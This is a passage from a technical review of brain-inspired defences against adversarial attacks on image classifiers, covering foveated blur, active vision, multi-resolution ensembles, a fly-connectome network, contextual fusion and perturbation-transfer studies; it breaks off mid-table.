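Shah and Raj keep the pixel grid and reduce the quality of the picture away from the fixation point. Their method, R-Blur, works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture, to imitate the variable firing of photoreceptors.
2. Make a colour copy and a grey copy.
3. Estimate the sharpness of colour vision and of grey vision at each pixel, from its distance to the fixation point.
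4. Blur each copy more where its estimated sharpness D is lower. The width of the blur is 0.05 · W · (1 − D), where W is the width of the visual field. In a field 224 pixels wide, a sharpness of 0.5 gives a blur with a standard deviation of 5.6 pixels.
5. Blend the two copies, giving colour more weight near the fixation point and grey more weight further out.

An ordinary network trains on the resulting images. At test time, DeepGaze-III, a model of human gaze, picks five fixation points for each image, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

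Shah and Raj tested R-Blur on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Ecoset, a collection of about 1.4 million images in 565 everyday categories. They attacked each picture with 25 steps of Auto-PGD. On Ecoset and ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 0.002 (half the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file), R-Blur had an accuracy of 35% to 44%, compared with about 10% for the undefended networks. With a limit of 0.004, R-Blur had an accuracy of 18% to 22%, compared with zero for the undefended networks.

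The study also retested earlier defences on ImageNet, using versions of a small ResNet. "Attacks" is the average result over several small L∞ and L2 limits, the largest L∞ limit being 0.008 (about 2/255). "Corruptions" covers 17 types.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal resampling (Reddy and colleagues) | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
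| V1 front end (VOneNet) | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Retinal resampling lost nearly all its benefit in this test, which used 1,000 classes instead of ten, a stronger attack and a different method of choosing fixation points. Because of these differences, the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the gains on ImageNet10 don't carry over to harder tasks.

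R-Blur was the most accurate on corrupted images, but it was less than half as accurate as adversarial training under attack and no more accurate on clean images. Shah and Raj excluded Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur from the corruptions because R-Blur applies both during training. They kept other kinds of noise and blur, however, and Laugros and colleagues had found that robustness to one kind often extends to others.

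In tests on ten Ecoset classes with an L∞ limit of 0.008, the full R-Blur method raised accuracy under attack from nearly zero to 45%. Removing the noise from training reduced robustness most, followed by removing the adaptive blur. Noise also contributed most to VOneNet's robustness. A uniform blur of similar strength helped very little and lowered clean accuracy, so varying the sharpness across the picture seems to matter. Using several fixation points also helped, while reducing colour made only a small difference.

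Shah and Raj used the same fixed noise for every test image to avoid gradient masking. Averaging ten gradients per step did not make the attack stronger. They also used a certification method that classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and derives a radius within which the most common label almost certainly cannot change. On 200 images, the certified accuracies were close to those measured under attack. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single classification, but the result makes it unlikely that masking accounts for most of the gain.

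However, the attacker could not try to redirect the gaze model, because Shah and Raj chose the fixation points using the unaltered image and kept them fixed. Better gaze control might also help the classifier. When they tried 49 fixation points and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right label, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by ten percentage points. This overstates what a real system could achieve, because picking the successful point requires knowing the label.

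### Classifying from several glimpses

An active vision system chooses where to look while it classifies. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested two existing systems that were not designed as defences.

GFNet first processes the whole picture, reduced to 96×96 pixels. A small network then picks a point of interest, and GFNet crops a 96×96 patch around it from the full-resolution picture and updates its prediction. It normally repeats these steps until its prediction is confident enough, but Mukherjee and colleagues switched off early stopping so that it always used every glimpse.

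FALcon starts from a grid of points. At each point, it examines a small window and either moves on or widens the window in up to four directions until the whole object fits inside. An ordinary ResNet-50 then classifies the contents of the most promising window.

Mukherjee and colleagues used only transferred attacks. They computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-34 or ResNet-50, using PGD and three related attacks with ten steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255, and then tested each system on the altered images. They did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ranges below cover all four attacks.

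| System tested | Attacks computed on ResNet-34 | Attacks computed on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 11.6–31.6% | 0% |
| FALcon | 29.4–49.8% | 12.1–37.5% |
| GFNet | 41.2–57.8% | 32.3–51.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 46.9–47.6% | 46.8–47.7% |

The ResNet-34 attacks give the fairest comparison, because the attack in the last column is white-box for the ordinary ResNet-50. GFNet was still much more accurate than the ordinary network under the ResNet-34 attacks. Under PGD from ResNet-34, it scored 57.8%, higher than the adversarially trained network's 47.6%. But GFNet fell about 17 points from a clean accuracy of about 75%, while the adversarially trained network fell only 0.3 points from 47.9%.

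Part of GFNet's advantage may come from how much it differs from the network used to compute the perturbations. GFNet learned from 96×96 images, while that network sees the picture at a higher resolution. Mukherjee and colleagues name training at low resolution as one source of the robustness. They also show pictures in which a perturbation misleads FALcon from some starting points but not others, as expected from the averaging argument. These results measure resistance to transferred attacks. Accuracy could be far lower in a white-box attack, where the perturbation is computed on GFNet or FALcon directly.

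### Several resolutions and many layers at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported much higher robustness, at the limits that RobustBench uses. They took their inspiration from eye movements, including microsaccades, the tiny involuntary jumps that shift the image on the retina even while a person stares at one spot. Instead of showing the network one view after another, they show it several at once:

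1. Reduce a 32×32 CIFAR image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, and keep the original as well.
2. Enlarge all four versions to the same size, adding noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.
3. Stack them into one input with 12 channels instead of three.
4. Fine-tune a ResNet-152, already trained on ImageNet, to classify the stack.
5. Train a simple linear classifier on the output of each internal layer, and combine the predictions of these layers.

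The last step is based on an experiment with an ordinary ResNet-152. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network to change its final prediction, for example from dog to car, classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted dog. Perturbations aimed at early or middle layers also left the later ones mostly unaffected.

Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer override the rest. A rule called CrossMax is designed to prevent this. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the following scores, and an attack has fooled only the third.

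| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's highest score | Dog, after subtracting the layer's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The plain averages are 3 for cat and 5.7 for dog, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives the last two columns. It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class, or another fixed rank such as the third highest. The middle values here are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the label stays "cat".

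The best model without adversarial training combined three networks, each of which already combined its own layers. Its robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's setting for random models, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The highest RobustBench scores at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised this model's accuracy to about 78% and 51%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested only 128 images for the CIFAR-10 figures and 512 for CIFAR-100.

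They also observed that attacks on the model changed images in ways a person could interpret. When they started from a blank image and altered it to raise the model's score for a class, the result resembled that class. They took this as a sign of robustness, because adversarially trained networks often behave the same way.

### The re-evaluation with adaptive attacks

Later in 2024, two groups jointly tested the defence with attacks designed for it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the released code. They did not test the strongest versions, which combined three networks or used adversarial training, because those were not public. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images per dataset, averaged over ten runs.

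| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

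The final score on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% expected from guessing. With only 100 images, each score could be off by several points, but not by the 51 points between the AutoAttack and final scores on CIFAR-10.

CrossMax was the largest obstacle for the attack. In the example above, cat's score of 0 is a layer's highest score minus itself, so a tiny change to the picture cannot alter it. Dog's score of −1 comes from layer 2 alone, so the attacker learns from the gradient how to influence layer 2 but nothing about layer 1. In a deep network, the layer that determines the result keeps changing during the search, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended this as a defence. Zhang and colleagues searched for perturbations on a simpler model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, so that every layer contributed to every gradient. They then tested the perturbations on the real model.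 This worked better than attacking the real model directly, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The random noise and shifts added a second obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found sharp spikes that largely disappeared once they fixed the randomness. They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The attack found one in only 60% of cases, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

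The experiment on separate layers had the same weakness. A perturbation designed to fool the last layer need not fool the others, so their correct predictions don't show that they would resist an attack aimed at all of them. This problem affects any model with several branches, including one that combines several glimpses. Measuring such a model's robustness requires an attack loss that covers every branch and a combination rule that passes gradients to all of them during the attack's search.

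*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking even in fully differentiable models. It also found that a randomised ensemble of diverse models could mislead ordinary PGD. AutoAttack was effective against that ensemble, so a standard attack can succeed against one multi-branch model and fail against another.

Because of a programming error, the first version of the re-evaluation measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, which allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. They also note that some perturbations are indeed interpretable, but that this did not make the model robust.

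### A network wired like the fly's visual system

Foveation and multi-scale branches copy general properties of vision. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested FlyNet, which copies the fruit fly's visual system much more literally. Its 45,669 model neurons are connected according to that system's connectome, a map of its individual nerve connections. The network is recurrent, meaning its activity at one moment affects its activity at the next.

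Garcia-Duran and colleagues had networks judge, from computer-generated grey video, whether an approaching sphere or cube would hit or miss the viewer. The networks first learned to estimate motion from an animated film. A small additional network then learned to predict a hit or a miss from their activity. Adversarial attacks changed the texture on the object's surface, so the perturbation moved and grew with the object. The six corruptions were noise on the texture, noise on the frames, shot noise, flicker, jittery motion and fog. The researchers measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation strength.

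FlyNet was compared with two other recurrent networks that have the same kinds of neurons and the same dynamics but lack the fly's exact wiring between individual cells.

| Network | Connections | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 1.51 million | 734 |
| CTRNN | 7.51 million | 11,593 |
| sCTRNN (CTRNN with most connections removed) | 1.51 million | 1,513,361 |

The two less constrained networks were more robust than FlyNet under almost every perturbation, and FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every adversarial attack. All three did well on the corruptions, with small gaps between them. However, FlyNet did better than sCTRNN on flicker.

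All three networks are recurrent, so the comparison cannot show whether recurrence helps. It suggests that the fly's exact wiring is not needed for robustness, and that a network can do better without it. The sCTRNN has as many connections as FlyNet, so the number of connections alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the sCTRNN has about 2,000 times as many adjustable parameters and went through extra training. There was also only one trained copy of each network.

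To study recurrence itself, Garcia-Duran and colleagues varied the number of times that RAFT, an unrelated motion-estimation network, refines its answer. Twelve rounds made RAFT more robust than one or six to white-box attacks, flicker and noise on the frames. They did not change its robustness to transferred or gradient-free attacks, and they made it more vulnerable to fog and jittery motion. In versions of RAFT that received the same coarse input as FlyNet, extra rounds had little or no consistent effect. The extra rounds in the original RAFT helped against white-box attacks but not transferred ones, possibly because they make the gradients less useful to the attacker.

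Using more video frames had a clearer effect. An ordinary convolutional network that saw five or ten frames at a time was more robust to all six corruptions than one that saw two. The fly-like networks also carry information from frame to frame, which smooths out changes such as flicker. This benefit depends on video, so a classifier that receives a single photograph would not get it.

FlyNet's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation, about a quarter as much as CTRNN and roughly 150,000 times less than RAFT with twelve rounds. But the sCTRNN needed just as little, so the reduction comes from having few connections rather than from the particular ones a fly has.

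The fly's circuit also has a weakness. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, and both flies and people see it move backwards. The fly's motion detectors use the usual relationship between the brightness at one point and at a neighbouring point a moment later, and the illusion reverses it. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that adversarial textures reverse it too. A texture they designed only to reverse this relationship, without using FlyNet, lowered the network's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3 for objects on course to hit.

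## Separate networks for object and context, combined before the decision

A *modular classifier* trains separate networks on different tasks, for example one to recognise objects and another to recognise scenes, and a final layer combines their outputs into a single label. The design is inspired by the division of labour between areas of the brain, which lets an animal make up for poor information from one sense with information from another. Reddy and colleagues' cortical model also uses parallel branches, which receive several views of a picture, but every branch learns the same task.

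### Modularity and independent failures

Neuroscientists test for modularity by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a second area does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. In one type of network trained on several tasks, switching off single units produced no double dissociation, but switching off certain combinations of units did. They also found that ordinary vision models represent the content and style of a picture separately, even though the same units carry both.

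Ordinary vision models have almost no robustness to attack, so this hidden modularity is not enough to make a model robust. Modular classifiers designed for robustness separate their pathways more strictly. Each pathway is a network with its own parameters and usually its own training data.

The argument for separate networks depends on their failing independently. If a perturbation harms one network but not another, the combined decision can still be right. Suppose three networks each misclassify 10% of altered images, and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, two or more networks are wrong on only 2.8% of images. If all three fail on the same images and choose the same wrong labels, the vote is wrong on 10% of images, the same as a single network.

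Object and background classifiers seem to make different mistakes. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) cites an experiment by Taesiri and others on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object classifier got wrong. But those images were unaltered, so the two classifiers might still fail on the same images under attack.

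Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov (2020) write in *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* that the approach works only if the two networks are distinct enough to fail on different inputs and the combination gives each enough weight to correct the other.

### Contextual Fusion

Akumalla and colleagues used two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on ImageNet to recognise objects and the other trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and libraries. Each network turns a picture into 512 features. The joint classifier joins the two sets of features, and a single trained layer converts the resulting 1,024 features into a label.

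Most of the experiments used MS COCO, a collection of photographs with a box drawn around each labelled object. Akumalla and colleagues kept only pictures in which the object filled at most half the image, so that enough background remained for the scene network to use. This left 7,500 images in 24 classes, and they used a quarter of the images for testing.

They first blurred the area inside the object's box and left the surroundings sharp. At a blur width of σ = 10, the joint classifier was 10 percentage points more accurate than the object network on eight classes with different typical surroundings, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets. It was only 5 points more accurate on eight classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, horses and sheep. This difference is expected under the first condition, because an indoor scene makes an aeroplane unlikely, while a field suits both a horse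 and a sheep.

However, the experiment protected the scene pathway by keeping the background sharp. A shaking camera would blur the whole picture. The joint classifier also had twice as many features as the object network, and Akumalla and colleagues did not compare it with a pair of object networks, so some of the gain might come simply from adding a second network.

Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024) address the first of these problems in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* by repeating the test with the whole picture blurred. The joint classifier still did better than either network alone, particularly when the classes had different surroundings. But the researchers also added two trainable convolutional layers after the point where the pathways meet. In the single networks, only the final layer was trainable, so the extra training could account for part of the improvement.

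The adversarial tests in the 2020 paper used FGSM, the one-step attack. On MS COCO, the object network's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the attack grew stronger. The scene network's accuracy fell more slowly, and the joint classifier's was in between. On unaltered images, the joint classifier was as accurate as the object network. The joint classifier's final layer gave the two pathways almost equal weight.

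On CIFAR-10, the joint classifier was only slightly better than the object network under attack. CIFAR-10 images contain little background, and the scene network was about 60% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 85% for the object network. Training therefore gave most of the weight to the object features, and when the attack corrupted them, the scene features were too weak to correct the decision.

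### An attack on both pathways

In all these tests, Akumalla and colleagues computed the perturbations with a white-box attack on the object network alone. The scene network received only a transferred attack, which may be why it held up better. They report no attack on the joint classifier, though one would be easy to run because it is an ordinary network whose gradient passes through both halves.

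A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Each network's margin, which is its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one, is 4. The classifier adds the two margins and is right as long as the sum is positive. The attacker can change each of two pixels by 1.

- Raising the first pixel by 1 lowers the object margin by 4 and the scene margin by 3.
- Raising the second pixel by 1 lowers the object margin by 1 but raises the scene margin by 3.

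An attack on the object network raises both pixels. An attack on the sum raises the first pixel and lowers the second.

| | Object margin | Scene margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Attack on the object network | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Attack on the sum | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The first attack fools the object network, but the scene network corrects the decision. The second attack is the same size in every norm and fools the combined classifier, even though the object network is still right.

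The combination is still slightly harder to fool than either network alone. The attacker needs to change each pixel by more than 0.80 to fool the object network, 0.67 to fool the scene network and 0.89 to fool their sum. How much a second pathway helps depends on how the two gradients relate and on the norm. Suppose both networks have margin m and gradients of length g, and the gradients are at right angles. The sum then has a margin of 2m and a gradient of length √2·g, so the shortest L2 perturbation that fools it has length 2m/(√2·g), about 1.4 times the m/g needed for one network.

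If one network depends only on the object's pixels and the other only on the background's, the separation is useful when only the object is blurred, but it gives no advantage against an attack with an L∞ limit. That limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change both regions as much as if each were the only target.

### How much weight each pathway gets

When an attacker alters the input to one pathway, the unaltered pathways do not necessarily prevent an error. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on systems with three separate inputs. One system identifies actions in kitchen videos from the images, the motion between frames and the sound. The attacker could change only one input, by up to 8/256 for images or motion, but computed the change with ten steps of PGD using the gradients of the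 whole system. The table shows how often the system correctly identified both the verb and the noun of the action.

| Method of combination | No attack | Images attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined before the final layers | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of three networks' scores | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained gate | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
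| System without the attacked input | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

The two unaltered inputs were enough for 22% to 26% accuracy, but the usual ways of combining all three inputs reduced it to zero. As in the CrossMax example, one extreme score can outweigh two correct ones in an average.

The trained gate is a small network that compares the features of the three inputs and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The system then gives most weight to a combination that excludes that input. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the gate and the combining layers on attacks computed against the complete system, and tested them with attacks of the same kind. The gate recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on clean data.

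The gate identified the attacked input more reliably in a street-scene task, where a camera image and two depth maps contain much of the same information, than in the kitchen videos, where the inputs overlap less. This conflicts with the first condition of Akumalla and colleagues, because pathways must differ to fail independently but must share information for one to expose a fault in another. With only an object and a scene pathway, a disagreement does not show which is wrong. Both pathways also receive the same picture, so an attack on it can affect both.

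Akumalla and colleagues avoided the problem of detection by assuming that the attack targets the object network. They added a penalty to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + α · ‖θ_object‖²

Here θ_object is the set of weights the final layer gives to the object features. A larger α pushes these weights towards zero, so the scene features count for more. With α = 10, the joint classifier was almost as accurate under attack as the scene network alone and remained accurate on unaltered images. It also did better than adversarial retraining at every attack strength.

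That comparison favours the penalty, because the attack targeted only the object network. In the two-pixel example, counting the object margin at a quarter of its value leaves a comfortable sum of 3.75 after that attack. But reducing the object network's weight makes the classifier depend more on the context network, so an attack on the weighted sum succeeds once each pixel changes by more than 0.74, compared with 0.89 when the two networks have equal weight.

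Janouskova and colleagues choose between predictions separately for each image. A detector finds likely objects and gives each an "objectness" score, which measures how much that part of the picture looks like a complete object. A classifier then labels each object and the whole picture. The system multiplies the classifier's confidence in each object's label by that object's score. For the whole picture's label, it uses the highest score of any object. It outputs the label with the largest product. The table shows the results for a ConvNeXt-Tiny with no additional training.

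| Part of the picture used | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 82.4% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Standard central crop | 82.9% | 13.8% | 37.5% | 33.7% |
| Detected object | 82.2% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Object and whole picture combined | 83.4% | 25.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

Combining the predictions worked better than using the whole picture on all four test sets, though Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the improvement on ordinary images to the general benefit of using two predictions. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre achieved almost the same accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the central crop helped much less, so locating the object mattered there.

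Context can also reduce accuracy. On a set of artificial dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a network trained on detected objects scored 94.3%, the whole-picture network 37.9% and the combination 83.0%. The combination recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds, but still scored 11 points lower than the object network alone. These experiments tested unfamiliar backgrounds and styles, not adversarial perturbations. Because the combination uses the more confident network's prediction, an attacker might need to make only one network confidently wrong.

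### Judging parts and wholes separately

Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023), in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, divide the work differently. In people, the left half of the brain tends to process the details of a picture and the right half its overall arrangement. Their system imitates this division to identify 200 species of bird:

1. Eleven ResNet-50 networks each examine one part of the bird, such as the beak, wing or tail. The system adds up their probabilities to get a label based on parts.
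2. Another network labels the whole picture. (A further network examines the face.)
3. If the two labels agree, the system outputs that label and stops.
4. If they disagree, a second set of classifiers, called random forests, examines the parts again using hand-designed measurements of edges and gradients. Two matching labels out of three settle the answer. If all three differ, the system adds up the scores for each species.

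Siddique and colleagues compared this system with ordinary networks on the original pictures and on pictures altered by FGSM or an iterative attack of ten small steps. The limits on how much each pixel can change appear to be on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Lateralised system | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 57.4% | 50.2% | 35.4% |
| FGSM, limit 50 | 41.3% | 15.1% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
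| FGSM, limit 150 | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Iterative, limit 18 | 61.2% | 13.1% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Iterative, limit 50 | 54.3% | 5.0% | 31.1% | 24.7% |

The lateralised system scored highest in every test, by up to 49 points. But the perturbations came from a plain ResNet-50, so only that network faced a white-box attack. VGG and AlexNet are the fairer comparison because they faced the same transferred attacks as the lateralised system. Under the iterative attack with a limit of 18, the lateralised system kept 80% of its clean accuracy, compared with 84% for VGG and 82% for AlexNet. Much of its lead under this attack therefore reflects its higher accuracy on unaltered pictures, which it achieved with many more networks and with training labels for every part of the bird. Under FGSM with a limit of 50, it kept the largest share of its clean accuracy, 54%, compared with 45% for AlexNet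 and 32% for VGG.

The iterative attacks may also have been weaker than their limits suggest. Siddique and colleagues report a step size of 1, so ten steps could not change a pixel value by more than 10 if the units are the same. Limits of 18 and 50 would then allow the same perturbations, yet the results differ, so the reported settings must be incomplete or use different units.

Siddique and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to defeat both the parts and the whole. A white-box attacker could try to do this by making the whole-picture network and the sum of the part networks agree on a wrong species. The system would then stop at the third step without using the random forests, which are harder to attack because they have no useful gradients.

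### Comparison with ordinary ensembles

An ensemble combines several networks trained for the same task. The argument for ensembles is almost the same as the one for modular classifiers, and it applies whether or not the networks resemble parts of a brain. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), a perturbation that fools an ensemble must lie where the weaknesses of several members overlap, so training the members to have different weaknesses should leave the attacker fewer options.

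Some research on ensembles has used more demanding attacks than the studies of Contextual Fusion and lateralised learning. *DVERGE* (2020) trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Its tests include 50-step PGD attacks on 1,000 images, with five random starts, computed on the whole ensemble. It reports higher accuracy than earlier ensemble methods under both white-box and transferred attacks, and further gains from adding members. *TRS* (2021) compares ensemble methods using seven white-box attacks, including Auto-PGD. Diversity can therefore help even when the attacker targets every member, although adversarial training still dominates the RobustBench leaderboard.

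Combining different kinds of defence has been less successful. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined feature squeezing, which classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture if the results differ too much. The two alterations should complement each other, since reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

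He and colleagues first attacked each part separately. On CIFAR-10, they fooled the classifier on every image tested. The average L2 size of the perturbation was 0.214 without a defence, 0.945 with fewer colour levels and 0.205 with smoothing, so smoothing gave no protection. The combined detector was not much harder to fool than colour reduction alone. They also defeated an ensemble of specialised networks and a combination of three independent detectors. Perturbations designed for one defence often worked against others, and He and colleagues suggest this is one reason combining defences adds so little.

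Specialisation may still have some value. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020) reports that white-box attacks succeeded much less often on an ensemble of specialists than on an ensemble of ordinary networks. Unlike the studies of Contextual Fusion and lateralised learning, this comparison separates the effect of specialisation from the effect of using several networks. But a lower success rate for standard attacks is weak evidence without tests against attacks adapted to the voting rule, since He and colleagues defeated an earlier ensemble of specialists with adapted attacks.

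Some evidence suggests that separate pathways alone contribute little. Removing EVNet's M pathway left its robustness unchanged, and adaptive attacks removed most of the apparent robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble. In *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) trained four versions of a network with two parallel streams, with and without adversarial training and with and without rotated images. The adversarially trained versions were more robust to PGD, so having two streams was not enough on its own. The experiment cannot show whether the second stream helped, because it had no single-stream version.

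The evidence is more favourable for random noise. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks with a built-in modular structure were more robust to noise than networks without one, and generalised better beyond their training data. These gains apply to tasks that divide naturally into separate parts, and to random noise rather than chosen perturbations. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) goes further and gives each class its own isolated pathway, but it mainly describes practical advantages: lower energy use, decisions that are easier to trace, and the ability to retrain faulty pathways separately.

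If blur or an obstruction hides an animal, a context network can still use the field around it to help identify it, whereas two object networks may both fail because they rely on the animal's appearance. For adversarial perturbations, there is no comparable evidence that using separate object and context networks helps more than combining any two separately trained networks. A direct test would compare Contextual Fusion with a pair of separately trained object networks of the same size, and compute a white-box attack on each complete classifier.

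## Transfer of defences from one adversarial perturbation to another

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation, such as L∞ changes of up to 8/255. An attacker may use another kind, such as changing a few pixels by a large amount or slightly warping the whole image. Robustness *transfers* if a defence built for one kind of perturbation also raises accuracy under another.

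### Five kinds of perturbation

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured transfer with ResNet-50 networks and 100 ImageNet classes. They used five types of attack:

- *L∞, L2 and L1.* On pixel values from 0 to 255, the limits ranged from 1 to 32 in L∞, from 150 to 4,800 in L2 and from about 9,600 to 612,000 in L1.
- *JPEG.* The JPEG format describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns. This attack changes the strengths of the waves, with an L∞ limit on those strengths.
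- *Elastic deformation.* This attack moves parts of the picture instead of recolouring them. Each pixel takes its value from a nearby point, and smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move together.

Six or seven limits per type gave 32 attacks in total. Kang and colleagues trained networks against each type over its range of limits, then tested every network against all 32 attacks. In both training and testing, each attack targeted a wrong class chosen at random. The test attacks ran for 50 steps instead of the ten used in training, or 100 instead of 30 for elastic deformation.

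Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Networks trained on elastic deformation did better against elastic attacks than against the other types. When the training limit was 4 or more, accuracy generally rose against large elastic deformations and fell against every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, so the accuracies measured against it may be too high, but this does not affect the drops in accuracy against the other types.

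L2 training transferred better than L∞ training. Kang and colleagues compared networks trained with L2 limits from 300 to 4,800 to networks trained with L∞ limits from 1 to 16. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. Against the stronger half of the attacks, training with a single L2 limit of 4,800 worked about as well as, or better than, training with the best L∞ limit for each attack.

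One possible reason is that L2 training covers a wider variety of perturbations. In a 224×224 image, an L∞ limit of 16 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to about 6,200, but only if it is spread evenly over all the pixels. An L2 limit of 4,800 allows a perturbation nearly as long and lets the attacker concentrate it in fewer pixels.

### Why a single value of ε misleads

Limits for different attacks have different units. An L∞ limit of 4 is four steps of brightness, while an elastic limit of 4 is a distance in pixels, so setting both to the same number does not make the attacks equally strong.

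Suppose training against L2 perturbations raises a network's accuracy from 75% to 78% under small elastic deformations, from 10% to 40% under medium ones and from 2% to 3% under large ones. Testing only the small or the large deformations would suggest that robustness hardly transfers, while testing only the medium ones would suggest that it transfers well.

Kang and colleagues recommend a range of limits for each attack. The smallest should barely lower the accuracy of a network trained against that attack, and the largest should either lower it substantially or confuse people. When they deliberately used ranges of unequal strength, the L1 and elastic attacks seemed stronger than they did in the full results.

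A good range of limits does not make individual limits equivalent across attacks, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that do not depend on how the limits correspond. One such conclusion is that the same change in training raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against the rest, since rescaling the limits would not reverse either effect.

### A task in which no classifier can resist both attacks

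Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some pairs of perturbations, a classifier can be robust to either one but not both. They use an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image consists of one strong feature, which usually equals y, and d weak features, which follow normal distributions with mean y·η and variance 1.

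Suppose the strong feature always equals y, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.05. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all of them has a mean of 500 or −500 and a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum is therefore wrong only about three times in ten million. A classifier could use either the strong feature or the sum.

- An L∞ attack with a limit of 0.1 can lower every weak feature by 0.1. This moves the mean of the sum from 500 to −500, so the weak features now indicate the wrong class. The strong feature falls only from 1 to 0.9 at worst.
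- An L1 attack with a limit of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1. If the attacker spends the limit on the weak features instead, their sum changes by at most 2.

The proof compares images from opposite classes after different attacks:

| Image | Strong feature | Mean of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, no attack | 1 | 0.05 |
| Class 1 after the L∞ attack | 1 | −0.05 |
| Class −1, no attack | −1 | −0.05 |
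| Class −1 after the L1 attack | 1 | −0.05 |

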